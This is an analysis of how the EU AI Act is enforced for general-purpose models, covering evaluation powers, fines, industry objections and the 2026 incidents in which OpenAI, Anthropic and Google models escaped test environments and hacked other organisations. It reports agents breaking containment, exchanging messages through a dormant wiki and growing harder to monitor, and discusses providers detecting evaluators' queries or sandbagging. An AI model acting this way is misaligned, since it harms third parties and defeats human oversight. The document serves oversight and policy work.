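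In June 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel, the maximum, for renewable two-year terms. Most are academics. Two of the experts, Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider during their term or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must also declare relevant interests, including those of close family members, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

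An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60. Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies that information. The AI Office can close an alert without taking measures, and the regulation doesn't expressly require it to give reasons.

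The panel may find it hard to gather evidence for an alert from inside a company. A rapporteur (the member leading a task) can ask the AI Office to request information from a provider if a third of the members approve. Only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may read what the provider sends, so the other 57 members would have to vote without seeing it. The regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently work unpaid. Alerts therefore seem likely to rely mostly on public research and incidents.

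The panel can also influence a case in other ways. For example, it contributed questions to the AI Office's recent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That account covers the panel's work up to 23 November and doesn't mention any alerts.

### What the Commission can gain access to

The Act lets the Commission request access to a model through programming interfaces (APIs) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the implementing regulation, a decision requesting access must state the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including the deadline. Under Article 92 of the Act, the request must also give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and mention the fines for refusal.

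The decision can set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model responds and how many queries it can handle. This prevents a provider from granting access that is too slow to be useful. Suppose a test consists of 1,000 hacking tasks and the model needs 100 queries for each. The 100,000 queries would take almost seven days at ten a minute, but less than two hours at 1,000 a minute.

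The regulation lists several kinds of access that the Commission may request:

- use of the model through an API
- internal access at the provider
- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model

The list is not exhaustive, and access can extend to everything the provider's employees can reach. This goes well beyond the black-box access outside evaluators have usually had. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help evaluators check whether they are testing the version customers use, with the same filters. Employee-level access might also include a version of the model that does not refuse requests, if staff have one.

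The main limit on the Commission's power is that its access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. Testing whether a chatbot's refusals work might need only an API, so demanding the weights would be hard to justify. The provider must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

Taking a copy of the weights would create the most serious security risk. The Commission could often avoid this by working on the provider's own computers, which the regulation allows. The choice should depend on whether the provider could interfere with the results there.

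### Turning off the provider's logs

The Commission can require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider with such logs could train its model on the test questions, or recognise the Commission's queries and serve a more cautious version of the model only to the Commission.

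CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected to this power in its response to the draft, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It argued that logs help companies monitor security, which Article 55 requires for systemic-risk models, and that switching logs off could also breach data protection or financial rules. It proposed confidentiality promises and controlled test environments instead.

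The security concern is legitimate, because the provider might not notice if an attacker took over the Commission's account while logging was off. But a promise not to look at the logs is weak protection when the Commission suspects the company of misleading it. The words "to the extent necessary" leave room for a compromise in which the provider records who logged in and when, but not the prompts and answers. The Commission could keep its own full log, which it would need anyway if the provider later disputed the results.

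### Appointed experts

The Commission can run the tests itself or have independent experts run them. It can choose the experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them, hire them under the EU's procurement rules or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission. The expert must declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

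The Commission weighs these factors, so a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. This keeps more qualified experts available, but looking back only 12 months could miss important connections. An evaluator who earned half their income from a provider until 13 months ago might still hope to work for it again. The Commission should look further back in such a case, which it can do because the period is "at least" 12 months.

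Providers can submit reasoned observations if they think an expert isn't independent or qualified. The Commission may end the appointment in response only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, and even then it may keep the expert. The Commission can also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information.

CCIA Europe opposed direct appointments from the scientific panel because the panel's role includes raising alerts. Panel members who had voted for an alert could end up testing whether they were right. Under the panel's rules, if testing a model could affect a member's impartiality in another panel task, the Commission must give that task to someone else. This rule protects the panel's other work but not the evaluation itself. Neither regulation expressly bars members from testing a model after voting for an alert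 about it. The Commission could avoid the appearance of bias by choosing someone who did not support the alert.

### Interim measures

A dangerous model could remain in use during testing and legal proceedings, so the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings. For the Commission to do this, there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the Commission must find that the provider appears to have broken the Act. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

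CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to remove its power to impose interim measures. It argued that the AI Act and the EU's general market surveillance rules allow such measures only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements. It also warned that interim measures could affect many products built on one model and might be technically unworkable for open-source models.

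The legal objection has some force. The implementing regulation relies on two provisions of the Act. One calls for detailed arrangements for evaluations, and the other for procedural safeguards for fines. Stopping a release fits neither description well. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it have a model restricted or withdrawn, and that interim measures only let it do so sooner. The EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the question if a provider challenged an order.

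The Act's penalties for ignoring an interim order are also unclear. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure under Article 93, but it doesn't mention interim measures. The Commission could still fine the provider for the underlying breach.

The provision on interim measures doesn't give the provider a right to be heard before the measures are imposed. However, a recital of the Act, as reproduced on the EU law website Springlex, gives providers the procedural rights in the market surveillance rules where they need more protection. CCIA Europe notes that these rights include a right to be heard. A provider could therefore claim a hearing, although an urgent case might leave little time for one.

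### Preliminary findings and fines

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. A provider that received the findings on 1 March 2027 would have until at least 22 March, because the count starts the day after receipt. The provider can ask for an extension before the deadline, but the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late.

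The provider's reply may not exceed 50 pages, or about 39,000 words if each page holds 4,700 characters. Supporting evidence can go in annexes that don't count towards the limit. That should be enough space for most arguments about how to interpret a test. The 21-day deadline matters more, because the provider might want to repeat the Commission's tests before it answers, and an uplift study would take far longer than that.

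The provider can also see the documents the findings rely on, with business secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually read the whole file without redactions, but they may not share what they learn with the provider. In a dispute about an evaluation, an outside expert might therefore be able to check test material that the provider's own engineers cannot see. Neither the provider nor the outside experts can see the Commission's internal documents.

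The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. Christoph gives a maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets no lower maximum for this. A large provider therefore can't lower its maximum fine by hiding a model that would fail the test.

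When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including a request for access to a model, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time a case spends before the Court of Justice doesn't count. If a breach ended on 1 March 2028 and the Commission requested access two years later, it would have until 1 March 2035, or until 2038 at the latest if it took further steps.

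### What industry asked for

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026 and took comments from 12 March to 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The law firm's summary and CCIA Europe's response show which terms changed before the Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July.

| Subject | Draft | CCIA Europe's request | Adopted text |
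|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, and up to two months for complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Length of the answer | 50 pages | Let the Commission waive the limit | 50 pages, with no waiver |
| Access to the model | Up to employee level | Use APIs where possible and treat model access as a last resort | Up to employee level, if appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
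| Logging | Commission can have it disabled | Remove this power | Commission can have it disabled to the extent necessary |
| Choice of experts | No formal right to object, according to CCIA Europe | Allow formal objections | Providers can submit reasoned observations |
| Interim measures | Allowed | Remove them, or at least add a right to be heard | Allowed, with no express right to be heard |
| Limitation period | Starts again after each interruption | Pause it instead | Starts again after each interruption |

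CCIA Europe's clearest gain was the extra week to reply. The Commission kept the powers that matter most for testing: deep access, control over logging and the option of appointing panel members. It did not ban experts from testing several competing companies' models, although CCIA Europe feared that this could leak trade secrets. It also did not expressly require experts to delete confidential data when their appointment ends, though they must maintain appropriate security and keep what they learn confidential.

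A deletion rule would have been worth adding, because it would protect providers without weakening the tests. Making APIs the preferred method would have weakened them, because backdoors and deliberate underperformance are hard to find through queries alone and are among the problems a provider's own tests are most likely to have missed.

Uuk reports on an open letter to EU leaders from three nonprofits (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify the training compute and evaluation results that providers report, because the strictest duties currently depend on companies' own declarations.

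### Staff and use so far

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph called the AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and cited a Pour Demain report that recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The two staffing figures may not cover the same jobs.

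As a rough illustration, suppose the AI Office tested one model for all four of the Code's specified risks, with five people on each risk for eight weeks, including preparation and writing up. These staffing figures are invented, but they would make the evaluation take 160 person-weeks. If each of the 36 staff worked 44 weeks a year, they would have about 1,580 person-weeks, enough for almost ten such evaluations a year if they did nothing else, or two if they could spend only a quarter of their time on formal evaluations. Testing a single risk would need a quarter as many people.

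Perhaps 5 to 15 providers are in the systemic-risk class, and some release several models a year, so the AI Office can't repeat every provider's tests. It would have to choose cases where a result looks doubtful or a mistake would be especially harmful. Appointed experts would add capacity, but Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models. The AI Omnibus has also given the AI Office more AI systems to supervise.

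Even a few evaluations could influence other companies, since the AI Office might test any of their models next. Christoph makes a similar point about the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect. It imposed no fines in the first year, but other platforms began to take compliance more seriously. However, the Commission had more staff for that law and years of experience enforcing competition rules.

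By early December 2026, no formal evaluation under Article 92 was publicly known. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg). The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, but it doesn't need to do so before testing a model. If the replies proved insufficient, it would have grounds for a compliance evaluation.

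## The first enforcement steps and the 2026 laboratory incidents

The AI Office's first publicly known enforcement steps were formal requests for information sent in August and October 2026. Between July and September, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' computer systems. These incidents raised the question of whether the Act's duties cover a model that a company is still testing, which the Act leaves unclear.

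### Technical compliance dialogues

The AI Office and model providers began technical compliance dialogues in the year before the Office gained its enforcement powers. According to the European Commission, providers sent the AI Office information and discussed with it how to better assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office planned to continue these talks after 2 August 2026 and "if anything, intensify" them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before that date as very cooperative.

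A company may be more open about a failed test when officials aren't building a case against it. But outsiders can't see what the AI Office asked or which answers it accepted, and the Act's fines for misleading answers apply only to formal requests. Before the powers took effect, Christoph argued that the AI Office's choices in its first months would affect whether providers treated the Code as a serious framework or "a voluntary gesture".

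The AI Office also prepared to do more of its own testing. It appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser to advise on model testing and evaluation, among other subjects, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### The August requests

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The safety questions covered three subjects:

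- **Security:** how the company protects its models and the buildings and computers that house them, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- **Outside evaluators:** how much access they get, and what the company does with safety recommendations from outside
- **Monitoring:** how the company tracks what people do with a model after release

Virkkunen later told the scientific panel that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

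The question about outside evaluators concerns a known problem, which is that they have often had too little time and information. The AI Office could use formal answers to check whether evaluators' access has improved since the office gained the power to impose fines.

The AI Office did not ask every provider its safety questions. Virkkunen explained that the office had already been in close dialogue with some of them, so a company that received no questions may have answered them earlier.

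The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the EU's copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, gives a slightly different account, citing a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, so the figure of more than 30 seems to cover all requests, with a smaller group asked about safety.

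Euractiv reports that if a company does not reply to a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for failing to answer.

Some observers worried that the AI Office would concentrate on too few risks. In early August, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Euronews (2026) that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cyber offence and loss of control. The copyright requests went beyond those two risks, but none of the three safety subjects Virkkunen described concerns discrimination or privacy, which the Code also expects signatories to consider.

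### The summer's incidents

In mid-July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking abilities in a closed test environment with limited internet access. DW reported that the models found a way onto the open internet while trying to solve the test problem, then targeted Hugging Face for material that might help them.

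International Security Journal's *OpenAI and Hugging Face detail AI-driven security incident* adds that the test involved several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. This detail later became important for the legal dispute.

On 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model had guessed credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

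All of these companies were running the kind of evaluation that Article 55 requires. To find out how well a model can hack, testers need to give it tools and time with few safeguards, but these conditions also make an escape more dangerous. The Code directs signatories to protect their evaluations, but its quality criteria mostly concern whether the results are accurate. The incidents suggest that evaluations should also have to meet a containment standard, particularly when testers suspect the model is good at breaking out.

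### What the companies reported

The duty to report serious incidents comes from Article 55(1)(c), which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reproduces. The Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

It was public knowledge by late August that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. OpenAI treated at least one other incident differently.

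| Incident | Timing | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI agents used a dormant German wiki to exchange messages | Spring 2026 | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry | May 2026, made public in September | None by 18 September |
| Anthropic models entered three organisations | Disclosed in late July 2026 | Anthropic supplied documents voluntarily |

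Independent security researchers, not OpenAI, disclosed the RubyGems incident on 11 September, alleging that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw in the registry. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

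The known facts don't establish that the Act required the missing report, as Soares says it did. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and if OpenAI's account is right, the agents may have caused no reportable harm. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since the one incident it clearly reported also seems to have been its worst.

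Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who confirmed a filing but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. The incident happened in the spring, so a report in September could have come months after OpenAI learned of it. Regnier added that reports are "not just a tick-box" and must describe the planned measures precisely.

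On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A better internal process should help, because a company can't report incidents its staff never pass on, but the company is still the first to judge whether an incident is serious. Fischer and Presta (2026) made the same criticism at the end of November in *AI Goes Off Script*, writing that companies decide how, when and what to report after such escapes.

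### The October requests

The Commission's further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 9 October, when Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission was demanding information from both companies. The companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient. The Commission had said it would demand information when informal contact was not enough.

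According to a Commission spokesperson, whose account Uuk summarises, the AI Office wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices

It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had found signs of the same problem a month earlier in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Monitoring is used both to guard against escapes and to check test results, so the next evaluation could be riskier if monitoring becomes less reliable.

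The scientific panel held a special meeting on the same day, 9 October, about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission. The experts warned that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) gives this account, summarising a Euronews report. If the experts are right, the Commission's question about the number of incidents may be the most valuable one, because it covers incidents the companies had not thought worth reporting.

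On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as an investigation that would test whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Virkkunen said in Dublin the same day that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". She did not name the companies, and the subjects she listed (security, external evaluation and monitoring) match those of the August requests.

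### Models still in testing

The Act ties a provider's duties to placing a model on the market, and the incidents happened while the laboratories were running internal tests. Whether the laboratories broke the Act therefore depends partly on when those duties begin.

Several passages support the view that the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin at release. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development activity on AI models before they go on the market. Under Recital 97, those duties should apply once a company has placed the model on the market. The Act's definition of a provider also depends on placing a model on the market, so a laboratory with an unreleased model is arguably not yet that model's provider.

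Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters likewise concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because of Article 2(8).

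Other passages support an earlier start, since they would be difficult to explain if every duty began at release. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. Recital 114 calls for evaluations before a model's first release and for appropriate measures throughout its lifecycle. The duty to notify the Commission about a model's compute can also arise before training starts.

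The Code's safety and security chapter is more explicit. Signatories recognise that they should manage risks along the entire model lifecycle, including during development before release, and they agree to run lighter tests at trigger points. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. The European Commission likewise told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the start of the main pre-training run until they retire the model.

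But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If Article 55 did not cover an unreleased model, a signatory that neglected the Code's development measures would have broken its commitment to the Code, but not necessarily the law. The Commission's statement about the lifecycle isn't binding either.

A Commission official who spoke anonymously to Euronews took a narrower position than the Commission took in its statement to Soares. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reports that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The October question about where incidents had affected the EU fits the official's position, because that position makes enforcement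 depend on an effect in the EU.

Under the official's position, the Act applied only after the escape, so OpenAI would have had no duty under it to contain the test. The AI Office could then enforce the duty to report and perhaps the duty to reduce any continuing risk, but it could hardly penalise the company for the weak containment that caused the problem. To do that, it would have to interpret the duties as already applying during development.

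Article 2(8) also denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", but this gives the Commission little help with an accidental escape from a closed test. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Scannell similarly called it "a bit of a stretch" to apply the term "put into service" to an agent that escapes during development.

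The Commission may be able to avoid much of this dispute in the Hugging Face case. Digital SME, an association of smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch also take the view that the incident was reportable. But the dispute could return if a company ran the same test with only unreleased models.

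A laboratory may sell model A while it tests model B. If B is an updated version of A from the same training run, the Commission's guidelines treat them as one model, so the duties that apply to A should also apply to B. If B comes from a new training run, the laboratory can argue that B has not been placed on the market. Its duties would then differ even if B behaved identically and did the same damage in both cases. When both models take part in one attack, as in OpenAI's test, the AI Office may have to work out from the logs which model did what.

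Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus about how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He attributes the difficulty to the Act's origins as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. Brando Benifei, the Member of the European Parliament who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, is more confident that the legal powers exist and thinks the AI Office mainly lacks political backing, resources and expertise. But the last power he lists is restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which does not settle how the Office's powers apply to unreleased ones.

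On balance, the Commission has a strong case for models already on sale and a weaker one for unreleased models. For unreleased models, the reference to development in Article 55(1)(b) gives it a serious argument, but Article 2(8) is an express exclusion, and a court may be reluctant to let a general duty override it. A company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released, so on the narrower reading the Act would not cover some of the most dangerous tests.

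### Possible formal proceedings

The Commission insisted throughout the autumn that it did not need new rules. It argued that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). Virkkunen also called the rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, The News International reported in *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

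A ban would do little about an escape from a test, however, because an unreleased model is not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that even when a model has been released, its provider can say it has shut that model down and now uses another. He thinks regulators should focus on preventing the next incident. They could check whether signatories have kept their promises to reassess risks and add safeguards after serious incidents. They could also make clear which measures they might demand, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

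On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption for research. If such a case concerned an unreleased model, it would rely on the broader reading of Article 55. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had not publicly found that either company broke the Act.

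## How the AI Office and national authorities divide the work

Under Article 88 of the Act, only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. The Office sent its first requests to companies that develop models. Most people encounter those models inside other products, such as recruitment tools or hospital software, which a national authority usually supervises. When a product fails because of its model, neither the AI Office nor the national authority can deal with the whole problem alone.

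The division dates from the negotiations on the Act. In a 2023 note to member states, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed keeping national supervision for AI systems but argued that the new rules for general-purpose models needed a more centralised body with strong links to scientists. One reason to centralise is that a model is the same in all 27 countries, so separate national investigations would mostly repeat one another.

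The Future of Life Institute explains that market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that supervise AI systems, already existed in EU product law. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor AI systems remotely and obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. They can also demand corrections and impose penalties.

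### A recruitment tool that fails an inspection

Suppose that in early 2028, once the high-risk requirements apply to recruitment, German inspectors test a tool that ranks job applicants. A small software company built the tool on a model from a much larger provider. The inspectors submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's age, and the tool ranks the younger applicant higher in 620 pairs. If age made no difference, the number would be about 500, and it would rarely differ from that by more than about 30 by chance.

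The inspectors then give the same CVs to the model directly, with neutral instructions. If it picks the younger applicant in 510 pairs, the fault probably lies in something the software company added, such as fine-tuning on an employer's past hiring decisions. If it picks the younger applicant in 610 pairs, the model is more likely to be the cause.

An authority could run this test with ordinary paid access to the model. However, the model may behave differently under neutral instructions, or its provider may have updated it since the software company built the tool. The test also wouldn't show why the model favors younger applicants or whether its provider knew about this.

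The authority can order the software company to correct its tool, whatever the cause. But if the model is the cause, other recruitment tools built on it may discriminate too, and the authority has no power to make the provider change the model.

### How a national authority gets help

The software company can't tell the inspectors much about the model, because the standard documentation it receives contains no evaluation results. Under *Article 75* of the Act, as amended in 2026, an authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request for information about the model if it has made all appropriate efforts and still can't finish investigating a high-risk system without it. The AI Office must supply the information within 30 days, and the authority must keep it confidential. The procedure borrows from the EU's rules on mutual assistance between national product inspectorates.

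The AI Office decides which information is relevant, and the office may have little to share. Discrimination is not one of the four risks the Code specifies, so the provider may never have tested how its model treats older applicants.

The authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the provider, including the power to test the model. Under Article 88, the request must be necessary and proportionate to the authority's work. The Future of Life Institute considers the ability to make this request more important than the right to information, because it lets authorities call for action against a model's provider.

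Even so, the Commission might find no breach. The Act doesn't require an ordinary general-purpose model to treat job applicants fairly, since that depends on how someone uses it. Unless the bias amounted to a systemic risk, the Commission could probably check the provider's documentation but not order the provider to retrain the model. The software company would have to correct the bias itself or switch to another model.

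Other channels connect the national authorities with one another:

- **Joint investigations:** an authority can propose one with the Commission, which would suit a tool that employers use in several countries.
- **Notices:** an authority must inform the Commission and the other member states of any measure it adopts and of the results of its risk evaluations. Spanish inspectors would therefore learn that the German ones had found a problem.
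- **Joint compliance evaluations:** some general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, can be used directly for a high-risk purpose. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, it must evaluate it in cooperation with the AI Office and inform the AI Board.

A rejected applicant can start the process by complaining to the national authority, which must take the complaint into account. The Future of Life Institute argues that the right to complain may extend to breaches by the model's provider, though nobody has yet confirmed this in practice. If it does, individuals would have an indirect route to the Commission. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission directly.

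### When one company makes both the model and the tool

If the model's provider also makes the recruitment tool, however, the AI Office supervises both, and the German authority can't take action against the provider itself.

| System | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| Recruitment tool built on another company's model | National authority |
| Recruitment tool from the model's provider or a company in the same group | AI Office |
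| AI safety component of a surgical robot, whoever made the model | National authority |
| AI system built into a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |

The surgical robot stays under national supervision because the AI Office's exclusive power does not cover AI systems related to products regulated under certain other EU laws, such as medical devices. It also excludes systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. A hospital could therefore use two tools from the same company, one for screening job applicants that the AI Office supervises and one for guiding surgery that a national authority supervises.

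An organisation that uses a system falls under the AI Office's exclusive power only if it also provides the system or belongs to the same group as the provider. The German authority could therefore still investigate an employer that used the recruitment tool.

If the authority suspects the provider of breaking the rules, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. It must name the provider, describe the facts, and say which rules it thinks the provider broke and why. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. For a request made on 1 February 2028, the deadline would be 1 June, and the provider could keep selling the tool in the meantime. That is a long wait for a company's applicants. The authority could have acted on its own if the same tool had come from the small software company.

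The AI Office also depends on national authorities in these cases. They must help it with inspections in their countries and with investigations that involve the data or AI system of a public authority, such as a public hospital. The AI Office must notify the authorities in the countries concerned before it restricts or withdraws a system.

### What the 2026 Omnibus moved to the AI Office

The AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), rewrote much of Article 75. The original Act already allowed the AI Office to supervise a system whose provider also developed the model. The final text makes that power exclusive, subject to the exceptions above, and extends it. It now applies when the model and the system come from different companies in the same group, which prevents a provider from changing its supervisor by moving an application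 to a subsidiary. It also covers AI systems that are part of, or qualify as, the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision must now report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority where the provider or its representative is based. The Commission must now also check these systems before release where the Act requires an outside assessment. It has to delegate the tests to notified bodies, independent organisations that assess products, and the provider pays for the tests.

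National authorities that need information about a model still use the same channel, and the Commission is still solely responsible for enforcing model providers' duties.

For AI systems, the AI Office has the general powers of a market surveillance authority, including on-site inspections. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but some procedural rules were not ready. Rules on access to case files and limitation periods were still in draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute responded to them in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The response broadly supports the draft but recommends more protection for people who give the Commission information.

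Central supervision can become complicated when two laws apply to one product, as with ChatGPT. OpenAI makes both the model and the application, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, who considers the DSA the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, while the AI Act covers duties concerning the model. Böswald recommends that the Commission teams responsible for the two laws connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix.

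The Omnibus limits how far the Commission officials enforcing the two laws can pool their evidence. Under its recitals, they may use information from an investigation under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies' rights, but the Commission could have to ask OpenAI twice for the same test results.

### What the AI Board does

The AI Office acts as secretariat to the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives. According to the European Commission, the Board advises the Commission on guidelines and draft legislation and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises AI systems used by EU institutions, attends as an observer. The Board met ten times between September 2024 and November 2026.

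The Board has limited influence over model testing. The Code was already finished when the Board and the Commission judged it adequate on 1 August 2025. Minutes published by the European Commission show that the Board's steering group on general-purpose AI received a briefing on an earlier draft in spring 2025, and that Board members wanted more consultation of member states. In the steering group, national officials can discuss model rules that they don't enforce themselves.

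The AI Office must also consult the Board before it tests a model. This consultation would be most useful if national authorities had already found faults in products built on the model. For example, if inspectors in three countries had found the same age bias in three unrelated recruitment tools, the AI Office would know to test the model for that bias.

Inspectors cooperate day to day in other parts of the Board. It has two standing subgroups, one for market surveillance and one for notifying authorities, which approve and monitor notified bodies. The market surveillance subgroup is also the official cooperation group for the Act, according to *CHAPTER VII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the governance rules. A separate subgroup worked with medical device regulators to answer common questions about how the Act fits with medical device rules, which should help authorities that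 inspect hospital tools.

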